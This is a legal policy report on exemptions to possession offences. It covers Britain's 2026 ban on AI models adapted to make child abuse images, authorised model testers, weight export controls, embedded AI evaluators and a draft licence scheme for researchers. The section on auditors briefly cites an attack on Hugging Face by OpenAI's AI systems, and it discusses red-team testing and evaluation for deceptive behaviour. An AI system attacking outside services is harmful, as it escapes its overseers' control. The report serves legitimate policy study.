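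Permits suit the blogger best. New Zealand gave one to a blogger on 8 April 2019, about two weeks after the ban, on much the same terms as it gave individual reporters. The freelancer would have to pay the fee herself and wait, but would then know whether she could lawfully hold the file. Permits work badly for the newspaper, because nobody can apply for permission to receive a file they do not know is coming. The editor must delete important evidence about the attack or keep it illegally while she applies. A legislature could solve this by giving recipients 14 days to apply, provided they stored the file securely in the meantime.

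If the outcome depends on prosecutors, the newspaper is in the strongest position, because it did not ask for the file, the public interest is obvious and it can afford lawyers. The British guidelines also help the other two, because prosecutors judge what a person did, not who employs them. But neither would know whether they would be charged until the police had investigated and perhaps taken their computers. A search for one banned file can also lead the police to a reporter's confidential sources. Under the guidelines, prosecutors should take special care over sources, but the search may happen before a case reaches them.

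### Who decides who is a journalist?

An exemption for journalists requires somebody to decide who counts as one. In practice that is often the state, which journalists also investigate. In France, the man who challenged the offence argued that letting some people read a website because of their profession was unequal treatment, but the Constitutional Council did not need to rule on this.

New Zealand's system is the most open to the objection, because the censor who bans a document also decides who may read it. The censor's record was fairly reassuring. He granted the first permit for the manifesto, on 1 April 2019, to a group that wanted to challenge his ban, and his office refused only two of 65 applications of all kinds in five years. These figures leave out anyone who never applied because of the fee or the paperwork. A less tolerant censor could use the same power to refuse a hostile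 newspaper, and any censor who issues permits ends up with a list of who is reading what.

Edgeler's proposal would protect members of recognised complaints schemes automatically, instead of leaving the choice to the censor. But a blogger would need a permit while a newspaper reporter would not, and the state would still decide which schemes to recognise.

American law avoids the problem by giving journalists no special exemption. Matthews wanted a defence for anyone with a legitimate use for the images, not just for journalists. The press groups supporting him appeared to go further and claim a privilege for news gathering. The court called this "ill-advised" and pointed out that reporters must generally obey the same criminal laws as everyone else.

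A law can protect journalism without licensing journalists. The British defence for terrorism documents covers a person "carrying out work as a journalist", so the jury can consider what she was doing with the file without having to decide whether she belongs to a profession. This seems the best approach for manifestos and manuals, which reporters may need to read closely and quote. It gives less certainty than a permit, so a legislature could also offer permits to people who want an answer in advance.

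The case for extending the same protection to child abuse images is much weaker. Reporters can't publish them and can usually describe the crime from court records and interviews, without viewing the images. A reporter who needs to establish what is on a website can send the address to a hotline.

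## Britain's 2026 Act: prohibited AI models and authorised testers

British law has long banned images of child abuse, but not the AI models that offenders alter to produce them. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who adapt ordinary image models for this purpose and sell them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found an anonymous web page with links to altered models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, which the factsheet gives as a rise of 26,385%, from about 13 the year before.

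Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSA image-generator. It adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A, and sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, half the maximum for making an abuse image. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least 12 months also goes on the sex offenders register.

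### "Made or adapted"

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a CSA image-generator is a "thing" made or adapted for creating abuse images or facilitating their creation. The "thing" can be a file of model weights, even if its holder has no program to run it. It can also be a service, such as a website that lets customers use an altered model without giving them a copy.

The definition of an abuse image includes photographs and pseudo-photographs. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland it also includes the obscene drawings and cartoons banned in 2009, but in Scotland it does not. A model altered only to draw obscene cartoons of imaginary children would therefore be a CSA image-generator everywhere in the UK except Scotland.

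Many general image models could produce an abuse image if their safeguards failed, but the words "made or adapted for use" keep their developers and users outside the offence. English law has long used almost the same words to define an offensive weapon. A flick knife is made for causing injury and a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it, but a kitchen knife is neither. Like the kitchen knife, a general image model can be misused but was not made for that purpose.

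The weapons law also covers an ordinary article if the person carrying it intends to hurt someone with it, but section 46A has no equivalent rule. Someone who downloads a general model intending to create abuse images does not yet possess a CSA image-generator, though they commit a more serious offence as soon as they make an image. A person who holds an altered model commits the section 46A offence even if they never intend to use it, so a researcher who holds one needs a defence.

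The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. Section 46A contains no exception for developers, so the assurance depends on how courts read the definition. The assurance seems right for a company that sells a general model and tries to prevent misuse. A harder case is a developer who strips the safeguards from a general model and advertises it to people who want abuse images. The developer could say the change was meant for all kinds of images, but a jury could infer the real purpose from the advertising.

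### Who has a defence, and who must prove it

A person who was sent a generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another defence, which covers both possession and supply, protects someone who did not know or have cause to suspect that the item was a generator. It could help a person who passed on a large collection of models without knowing what one of them was for. The accused bears the legal burden of proving either defence, and neither covers making or adapting a generator.

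The defences leave a small gap. Suppose a student downloads what she thinks is a general image model and learns three weeks later that somebody had altered it to produce abuse images. She asked for the file, so she cannot say it was unsolicited. She can prove that for the first three weeks she did not know what it was, but not after that. If she deletes it the same afternoon, prosecution is very unlikely, but strictly she has no clear defence for the hours between finding out and deleting it unless she kept it in order to report it.

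The Act provides a defence for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for the purposes of criminal proceedings. Anyone can use it, and it covers making and supplying an abuse-image generator as well as possessing one. The accused must prove their purpose, but not that the act was necessary, which they would have to prove if they had copied an abuse image. A researcher who holds altered models to build software that recognises them could plausibly say that she is preventing crime. She would still have to persuade a jury, and the Act has no defence of legitimate reason if she failed.

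Members of the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom's staff and contractors, have defences like those they already have for making abuse images. They must prove that they acted for the purposes of their organisation's work, which for Ofcom means its online safety work. The same defence covers anyone who "assisted" Ofcom with that work, which seems to include an academic who advises it without a contract.

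Internet companies get stronger protection. They do not commit the offence by carrying users' data or by storing temporary copies to speed up delivery. A company that hosts users' files does not commit it either if it did not know that a file was a generator and, once it knew, promptly removed the file or disabled access to it. These rules apply to anyone who provides a service over the internet, including websites where people share AI models.

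The Act does not state who must prove whether an internet company met these conditions. The other defences require the accused "to prove" something, whereas a company that meets the conditions "does not commit an offence". That wording suggests the prosecution must prove that the company failed to meet them. But English courts sometimes expect a person who claims an exemption to prove it, so a company would be wise to record when it learned about a file and what it did next.

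If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or knowingly let it happen is guilty too. British companies and nationals can commit the offence abroad, so a British laboratory could not avoid liability by keeping an altered model on a server in another country.

### What is in force

Only some parts of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after it became law. They included sections 111 and 112, which let ministers create a defence for authorised testers. Section 72 was still not in force on 25 August. Under section 255, the Secretary of State chooses its start date by regulations.

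More offences started in the autumn. Powell, in *MOJ circular*, reported on 9 November that the Ministry of Justice had announced the start of offences covering pornography that shows strangulation, sex between certain relatives, or someone who is or pretends to be under 16. The circular covered only a few of the Act's offences and did not mention image-generators. There may have been a separate announcement about them, so anyone holding an altered model should check whether section 72 has started.

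The power to allow testing therefore started before the ban on altered models. That order is sensible, because otherwise a legitimate tester could become an offender on the day the ban began. The power is useful even before then, since a tester who makes a model produce an abuse image may already commit the offence of making one. But it protects a tester only after ministers have made regulations and then authorised that particular tester. Neither happened automatically when section 111 started in June, so a company would have to confirm both before it began a test.

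### What ministers can authorise

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers testing for two purposes. One is to investigate whether a technology, such as a suspicious model found on an offender's computer, may have been made or adapted to create prohibited material. The other is to find out whether a technology, such as a general model that a company is about to release, could be used to create such material. Authorisation can extend to anything done "in connection with" a test, which presumably includes storing the results and showing them to the engineers who have to fix the fault.

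The power in an earlier version of the bill covered only the investigation of CSA image-generators. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, announced a wider power in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). The wider power also covers testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

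In the memorandum that accompanied the amendments, the UK Government argued that developers who could not test their models could not tell when safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. Ministers wanted to set the details in regulations because the technology changes quickly and the conditions would be technical. They also wanted to authorise new testers promptly, so that there would never be a time when nobody could test a new kind of model.

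Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations before ministers can make them, because the regulations create a defence to serious crimes. Authorising an individual tester needs no parliamentary approval, and the memorandum describes it as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Ministers can authorise officials in the Home Office or other departments as well as outside organisations.

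Parliament could not practically vote on every tester, but somebody outside government should be able to see who has permission. Section 111 does not require ministers to publish a list of authorised testers or the reasons for refusing an application, and it gives no right of appeal. The regulations could add all three. Otherwise, a university that wanted to test a large company's model might never learn why ministers had authorised the company but not the university.

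Ministers may set conditions for testers and charge fees to recover the scheme's costs, including the cost of checking that testers comply. Thorough monitoring could make the fee high enough to deter a charity or a small university team, though a large AI company would easily afford it.

The regulations may also make breaking a condition a crime punishable only by a fine. According to the memorandum, the government was worried about authorised testers who seriously failed to follow safety conditions. The government had not settled on criminal penalties and was still considering alternatives.

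The regulations will also have to specify whether a tester who breaks a condition loses the defence. Suppose an authorised tester must delete every abuse image within seven days, but a software fault leaves one on a server for nine. The tester faces at most a fine if the defence still applies, but could go to prison for possessing the image if it does not. It would be better to remove the defence only for serious or deliberate breaches and keep it for minor ones, because otherwise careful organisations may decide that testing is not worth the risk.

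### The listed offences

An authorisation can protect a tester only against the offences listed in section 112. For England and Wales these include:

- making, showing, distributing or possessing indecent photographs of children
- possessing obscene drawings of children, abuse manuals or extreme pornography
- making, possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator
- creating a fake intimate image of an adult, asking someone to create one, or sharing one
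- publishing obscene material, or sending it over a public network.

The first item is the most important for testers because it includes making an image, and having a legitimate reason is not a defence to that charge. Regulations under section 111 could, for the first time, give a private company's staff a defence to it that doesn't require them to show they were investigating a crime.

The list has separate parts for Scotland and Northern Ireland, where many of these offences are in different statutes. UK ministers must consult the Scottish Ministers or Northern Ireland's Department of Justice before making regulations on devolved matters.

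In August the list omitted the new offences covering pornography that shows sex between relatives or people pretending to be under 16. This should cause testers little trouble, because those offences cover only possession and publication, and legitimate reason is a defence to both. The list also omitted section 99, on tools that make fake intimate images, and that could matter more.

### Section 99 does not ban possession

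Section 99 covers tools that produce fake intimate images of real people, often called nudification tools. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026, and in October the Home Office gave police non-statutory guidance on it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

| | CSA image-generators (section 72) | Generators of fake intimate images (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
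| Making, adapting or supplying | Banned | Banned |
| Possession | Banned | Not banned |
| How a court identifies the tool's purpose | Whether it was made or adapted for use for creating abuse images | Whether a reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied it for creating fake intimate images |
| Defence for taking all reasonable steps to prevent misuse | No | Yes, if the accused proves it |
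| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Covered by the testing power in August 2026 | Yes | No |

There is a fairly good reason to treat possession of these two kinds of tool differently. A tool that makes fake intimate images may have a lawful use because adults can consent to such images, but a model altered to make child abuse images has none outside investigation and testing because children cannot consent.

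Section 99, the narrower offence, does not make it a crime to hold a nudification tool, so a university can download one and study how it works without asking permission. To see what the tool produces, researchers can use pictures of consenting adults.

A company may have to adapt its own model to test how easily someone could turn it into a nudification tool. That could amount to making a generator, and an authorisation cannot protect the company because section 99 is not on the list of provisions it covers. The company could argue that a reasonable person would see the altered model as a test rather than a tool, or that it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse by locking the altered copy away. It could also use the defence for preventing crime. These are good arguments, but the company would have to make them after adapting the model, and the authorisation scheme was meant to avoid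 that.

Ministers can fix this by adding section 99 to the list through regulations. In its memorandum, the Home Office said it wanted this power partly in case a later law created an offence and Parliament forgot to add it to the list. Section 99 is part of the same Act, so its omission may be deliberate, but it could easily be an oversight of that kind.

### Should testing be compulsory?

The government promoted the testing power as a way to stop abuse images at their source. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that a new group would work to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and support researchers whom the testing might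 distress.

Jess Phillips, then the safeguarding minister, told PublicTechnology that the measure would mean legitimate AI tools "cannot be manipulated into creating vile material", but permission to test cannot achieve that. A company may learn from a test that its safeguards have failed, but section 111 does not require it to run the test or to fix what it finds. An offender can also take a model that passed every test and alter it on his own computer.

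The IWF was more careful. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said the change could make AI products safer before launch, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The statement of support that Greenberg quoted on the technology site DIGIT said the change "could be a vital step". By then, the IWF had counted 426 reports of AI-related abuse material in 2025, compared with 199 in 2024. It also had an interest in the outcome as a likely tester. Its existing agreement with prosecutors lets it assess and store abuse images but does not mention testing whether a model will create new ones.

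Digital Watch reported that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, also welcomed the power but said testing should be compulsory. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

Govender's point is strong. The companies most likely to apply for authorisation are those that already worry about abuse images, and a company that doesn't care can leave its model untested. It may prefer not to know whether the model can produce such images, since an engineer who has seen it do so cannot later say that nobody expected it.

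A duty to test would require more people to produce and look at abuse images. A developer with four employees could not easily store such images safely or look after the person who had to view them, so it would need an outside tester. The government would also have to decide what counts as passing and how to enforce the duty against a foreign developer that puts a model online but has no office in Britain.

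A reasonable compromise would be to make testing compulsory first for image models that anyone can download. Offenders can alter these models, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix faults after release, so testing before release is less necessary.

Section 111 can give outside testers such as the IWF a defence to a criminal charge, but not a right to examine a company's unreleased model. A company could obtain authorisation for its own staff, test the model privately and publish nothing. Ministers might be able to prevent some of this by requiring the company, as a condition of each authorisation, to report serious failures to the government.

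### A laboratory testing a general model

Suppose a laboratory in London wants to test a new image model before releasing it. The laboratory commits no offence under section 46A by holding the model, because it made the model for general use. If 2,000 prompts produce three realistic abuse images, the model still isn't a CSA image-generator, because its purpose hasn't changed. But the tester deliberately tried to create those images and has probably committed the offence of making them.

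A tester without authorisation would have to prove that making prohibited images was necessary to prevent crime. Ministers created the testing power so that companies would not have to rely on that argument. Under suitable regulations, an authorised tester could run the test, keep the images for as long as the conditions of the authorisation allow, and show them to the engineers.

The laboratory might also want to know how easily an offender could alter the model. To test this, its staff may have to make an altered copy, which could itself be a CSA image-generator. Once section 72 is in force, the laboratory should check that its authorisation covers adapting the model as well as prompting it, and that it covers each employee and contractor involved. It should also check that none of them is working from the United States, where British permission would not protect them from federal law.

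### A university examining a seized model

If police find an altered AI model on a suspect's laptop and ask a university computer scientist what it can do, both will need a defence once section 72 is in force, because the police supply the model and the scientist possesses it. Both have a good defence because they are investigating a crime. A letter of instruction from the police would be strong evidence of the scientist's purpose.

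Running the model is riskier for an investigator than holding it. If it produces an abuse image, she has made one, and under the 1978 Act she must prove that making it was necessary for the investigation. Five images might be enough to show what the model does, but 500 would be hard to justify. Before she starts, she should ask the police for a written authority under the section 46 memorandum. The memorandum does not deal with image generators, but the authority could cover the images.

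After the suspect pleads guilty, the scientist wants to keep the model to study how to detect others like it. She can no longer say that she holds it for his trial. She could argue that her study will help prevent crime, which is easier because the 2026 Act does not require her possession to be necessary. An authorisation under section 111 would be safer, because investigating whether a model has been altered to produce abuse images is one of the two purposes that the section names.

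Her project would fit less well if it involved no testing. A history of how offenders adapted these models might be valuable, but she could probably write it from police reports and would struggle to describe it as testing technology. If a colleague at another university asked for a copy of the model, sending it would also mean supplying a CSA image-generator, so she should refuse unless the colleague has permission too.

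### A hosting site that finds an altered model

If a user uploads an altered AI model to a British model-sharing website under a harmless name, the site commits no offence by storing it while its staff do not know what it is. If another user then complains, and a moderator finds comments under the file discussing the abuse images people have made with it, the staff almost certainly know enough that the site must promptly remove the file or disable access to it.

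The case is less clear if the complaint is vague and the comments are innocent. An ordinary person who has cause to suspect that a file is a generator loses the defence of not knowing. The rule for hosting companies depends on knowledge alone, so suspicion does not remove the site's protection. This is generous to the site, but if suspicion were enough, the site might delete every model that anyone complained about. A court would be less sympathetic if the moderators had deliberately avoided reading complaints.

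The moderator should not run the model to check whether the complaint is true, because a successful check would create an abuse image, and the hosting rule does not cover creating one. She also should not copy the file to her own computer, since she would then possess it separately from the site's storage and would have to prove that she did so to prevent or investigate crime.

The Act lets the site disable access to the file instead of deleting it straight away, so the site can block the download page, keep the file and call the police, who may want it as evidence. The exemption does not specify how long the site may keep a blocked file, and holding one for months without an instruction from the police would be unwise. The site should also consider the people who downloaded the model before it was blocked. A warning would tell innocent users to delete it, but once they read the warning,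 they could no longer say that they did not know what they had.

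## How a ban on model weights could admit researchers and auditors

Britain's ban on CSA image-generators covers models made or adapted for that purpose. General AI models worry governments for other reasons, such as the help they might give someone designing a weapon or breaking into computer systems. So far governments have mostly tried to control the movement of these models' weights across borders. No country appears to have made it a crime just to possess the weights, so a researcher who downloads them does not yet need an exemption. A legislature that banned possession would have to decide who could still hold a copy.

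### Export controls, a bill and a draft treaty

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send many countries the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Under the rule, an auditor in Boston could have kept a copy of such weights without a licence, but might have needed one to send the copy to a colleague in Brazil.

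China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 40 technologies that two ministries want to add to the country's export list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The list is still a draft, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

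The draft distinguishes using a model from receiving it. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television that said foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. The controls would apply when a company transfers the technology or runs it on servers abroad. A foreign auditor could therefore test a controlled model online but might be unable to get a copy. The same account said that two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration for releasing models openly.

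Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would come closer to banning possession. It would prohibit importing AI technology from China, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison, and downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as importing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require supervision of large collections of AI chips.

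| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Does it reach possession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's ban on CSA image-generators | Enacted in April 2026; ministers choose the start date | Making, possessing and supplying altered models | Yes |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Withdrawn | Sending the weights of powerful closed models abroad | No |
| China's export list | Draft, with registration already required for some transfers | Transferring listed technology abroad or running it there | No |
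| Hawley's bill | Proposal | Trade in AI technology with China | Not directly, but a download could count as an import |
| The institute's treaty | Proposal | Large training runs and AI chips | Not in its main limits |

Researchers can also face criminal liability for sharing model weights. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) finds that under German law, a researcher who publishes an image model may be liable for assisting users who create abuse images with it, if she at least accepted that users might do so.

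### When an auditor needs a copy

An auditor with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and can examine its internal activity while it answers a question. The developer cannot watch these tests or stop them by suspending the auditor's account. The copy also stays the same, whereas a company can update or retire its online version halfway through a study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that researchers often need a fixed version for this reason, and often want to compare a model before and after its safety training.

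Other people may also need the weights to check the auditor's work. Reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told a conference in October 2026 that evaluators' inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

But an auditor can't learn from a copy of the weights how a company trains, monitors or uses its model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI systems, which arose long before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.

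A small organisation may also be unable to run a copy. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and running it requires a rack of specialised chips. For a large unreleased model, supervised access at the company will usually be more practical and more informative. The case for a separate copy is strongest when the company refuses a test, when somebody disputes a published result, or when police find stolen weights and want to know what the model can do.

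### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered

In the autumn of 2026 both companies let outside assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic gave company equipment to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and gave them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

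Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories, EconoTimes reported. Within three weeks, Anthropic had applied these terms to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made it remove evidence, and describe in general terms what was missing.

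Readers therefore knew what METR thought but could not check most of its reasons. By contrast, in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The two reports addressed different questions, but it also seems likely that assessors who see more of a company's secrets will have to leave more out of what they publish.

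In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR and two research organisations, Goodfire and Transluce, as its assessors. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower. Transluce gets six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings.

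These agreements include some useful protections. Transluce takes no payment and can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee reporting a problem would usually be telling Apollo something that OpenAI had not confirmed.

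OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable if publication would help an attacker, but a company could also use it to postpone bad news.

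These assessors work on the companies' premises and with their consent. An outsider who dislikes a company's terms can instead study a model with public weights. A ban on possession with no exemption would remove that alternative, so anyone who wanted to study a banned model would have to accept its developer's conditions.

### Licences for drugs, germs and nerve agents

Legislatures have long let researchers hold things that are banned for everyone else. An American scientist who wants to study heroin, LSD or another drug in Schedule I, the most restricted class, needs a separate registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). She submits a protocol that sets out her purpose, the amount she needs and how she will store the drug. The health department judges her qualifications and the merits of the study, and the DEA considers whether the drug might end up on the illegal market.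 She must renew the registration every year.

The regulations give the health department 21 days to review a complete protocol, but the whole registration process can take far longer. Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration, and that the difficulties deterred some scientists from this work. Still, the DEA counted 542 people registered to study cannabis and its components in January 2019, up from 384 two years earlier.

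For about 50 years, even those researchers had only one lawful American source of cannabis, the University of Mississippi, and scientists complained that its product did not resemble what people actually used. The same problem could arise with AI, because a licence to hold a model is of little use if the only company that has the model refuses to supply a copy.

In 2025, Congress simplified registration for drug researchers in the HALT Fentanyl Act. For certain research, mainly federally funded studies and authorised drug trials, a scientist already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can start 30 days after sending a notice. A scientist without a registration should get a decision within 45 days. When the government adds a drug to Schedule I, some registered scientists who are already studying it can continue while the DEA considers their application, provided they apply within 90 days.

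The American rules for dangerous germs depend more on checking people and buildings. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax or Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. Registration lasts up to three years. The laboratory must keep an inventory, get approval before each transfer and report any loss immediately. Possessing one of these germs without registration carries up to five years in prison. A hospital laboratory that unexpectedly finds anthrax in a patient's sample does not need to register if it reports it and transfers or destroys the sample within seven days.

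The US select agent programme had 291 registered organisations in 2015 and about 230 in the early 2020s. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola with research on a bacterium outside the programme. The anthrax and Ebola research came to cost roughly two to five times as much per paper, but the study did not find that scientists had stopped publishing. Large institutes can absorb the added cost more easily than small ones.

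Strict rules on reporting losses can also backfire. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. FBI agents questioned and arrested him. A jury acquitted him of lying to the agents about the vials but convicted him on 47 other counts, mostly about money and a few about a shipment to Tanzania. He went to prison for two years. Other scientists could easily conclude that if a vial went missing, it was safest to keep quiet and correct the inventory.

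The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, restricts toxic chemicals by purpose and quantity. A state may hold them for peaceful purposes, such as medicine and research, and for protecting people against chemical weapons, but only in types and amounts that fit those purposes. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes sarin and VX. It does not have to declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for medical or research purposes.

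The treaty also requires 30 days' notice before one state sends another a chemical from this group. The wait caused trouble for health laboratories that need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, to test seafood, a use the drafters had evidently not considered. States changed the rule in 1999 so that laboratories could send up to five milligrams for testing without the wait.

### Why a file is harder to control

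The one-tonne limit works for sarin because sarin cannot multiply by itself. A limit on the quantity of model weights would achieve little, because one copy can become a thousand in an afternoon. Theft is also harder to notice than with a vial, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Destruction is harder to verify too. An inspector can watch a laboratory burn its last sample of a virus, but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file.

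Files are in some ways easier to regulate because a computer can record every time someone opens one and limit how much data leaves the building over the network. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a two-terabyte model this way would take 200 days. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a hard drive, and it protects small models much less.

METR's experience gives some idea of the attacks a careful non-profit faces. METR (2026) described measures to protect confidential information, including restricting which programs its computers can run, encrypting certain sensitive files so that only approved machines can open them, and monitoring logs for unusual behaviour. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for public AI models in March and had tried in May to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they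 obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An auditor holding the weights of a leading unreleased model would be a much more attractive target.

### Safe harbours for good-faith research

Governments and companies have also protected researchers by promising not to punish them, without licensing anyone in advance. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two such promises. A company would promise not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting faults (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that testing (a technical safe harbour).

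*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* takes its definition of good faith from the US Justice Department's policy on computer security research, under which researchers must try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to promote safety. The paper also addresses favouritism, because researchers had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programme. It suggests that companies let universities or non-profits decide whose accounts to protect, or at least offer a proper appeal to anyone they suspend.

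More than 100 researchers signed a letter supporting the idea. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security faults, published a standard promise that AI companies can adopt. Such promises are voluntary and cover people testing a system that the company runs, so they would not help someone accused of possessing banned weights.

US copyright law offers a more formal model. It generally forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. The Librarian granted one to security researchers in 2015 and has renewed it repeatedly. In 2024 AI researchers asked for an exemption to test generative models for bias and other harmful behaviour, and the Justice Department supported them. The Librarian refused because the Copyright Office advised that the researchers were deterred mainly by fear of losing their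 accounts, not by the law on digital locks. The advice was probably correct, but neither the Librarian nor the companies had given the researchers any protection.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and has no defence for researchers who do so to find security faults. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating a defence for researchers who "meet certain safeguards", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). The campaign, which had sought the change for years, called this a major breakthrough. If the safeguards require researchers to belong to an approved body, the defence would work much like a licence.

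### A draft exemption

The exemption below was devised for this report by combining parts of these systems, and no legislature has proposed it. It assumes a law that makes it a crime to possess the weights of any AI model on an official list. The exemption treats released models, whose weights the developer has published, differently from unreleased ones. An independent regulator would run the scheme.

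| Clause | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The holder may test a listed model, study how to make such models safer, investigate a crime or leak, or check a published finding. For an unreleased model she must explain why supervised access is not enough. |
| Eligible holders | Anyone may apply, with or without an institution, if they pass a background check and have no financial interest in the developer. An unreleased model requires a licence. For a released model, the researcher sends a notice and may start after 30 days unless the regulator objects. |
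| Secure custody | The holder encrypts the weights, keeps them on named machines without an internet connection and logs every use. For unreleased models, two people must unlock the file together. A holder may use a shared facility instead. |
| Copying | The holder may make working copies and altered versions on the named machines, and must log each one. |
| Transfer | The holder may send a copy only to another authorised holder, once the regulator has confirmed the recipient's status. The regulator may order a developer to supply a licensed auditor. |
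| Incident reports | The holder reports a suspected leak within 24 hours. Prosecutors may not use the report against her unless she caused the leak deliberately. |
| Publication | The holder may publish her conclusions. The developer has 30 days to ask for redactions, and the regulator decides. |
| Expiry and deletion | Permission lasts as long as the project, up to three years, and is renewable. The holder then deletes every copy and certifies that she has done so. The regulator keeps a sealed copy. |
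| Appeal | The regulator decides on a licence within 45 days and gives written reasons. An independent tribunal hears appeals. |
| Foreign recognition | A licence from a partner country covers its holder's visits and remote work. Moving a copy requires permission from both countries. |

Two further rules would protect people who never planned to hold a listed model. Someone who came across one would have a defence if they reported or deleted it within seven days, similar to the rule for a hospital laboratory that finds anthrax. People who already had a copy when the ban began would have 90 days to delete it, apply for a licence or send a notice. Applicants could keep working until the regulator decided.

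The accused would bear only an evidential burden on any of these points. The regulator's records would show whether she had permission, so the prosecution could easily disprove a false claim. Police would have to check those records before arresting anyone for possession alone. University registers of sensitive material come with no guarantee that police will check them first.

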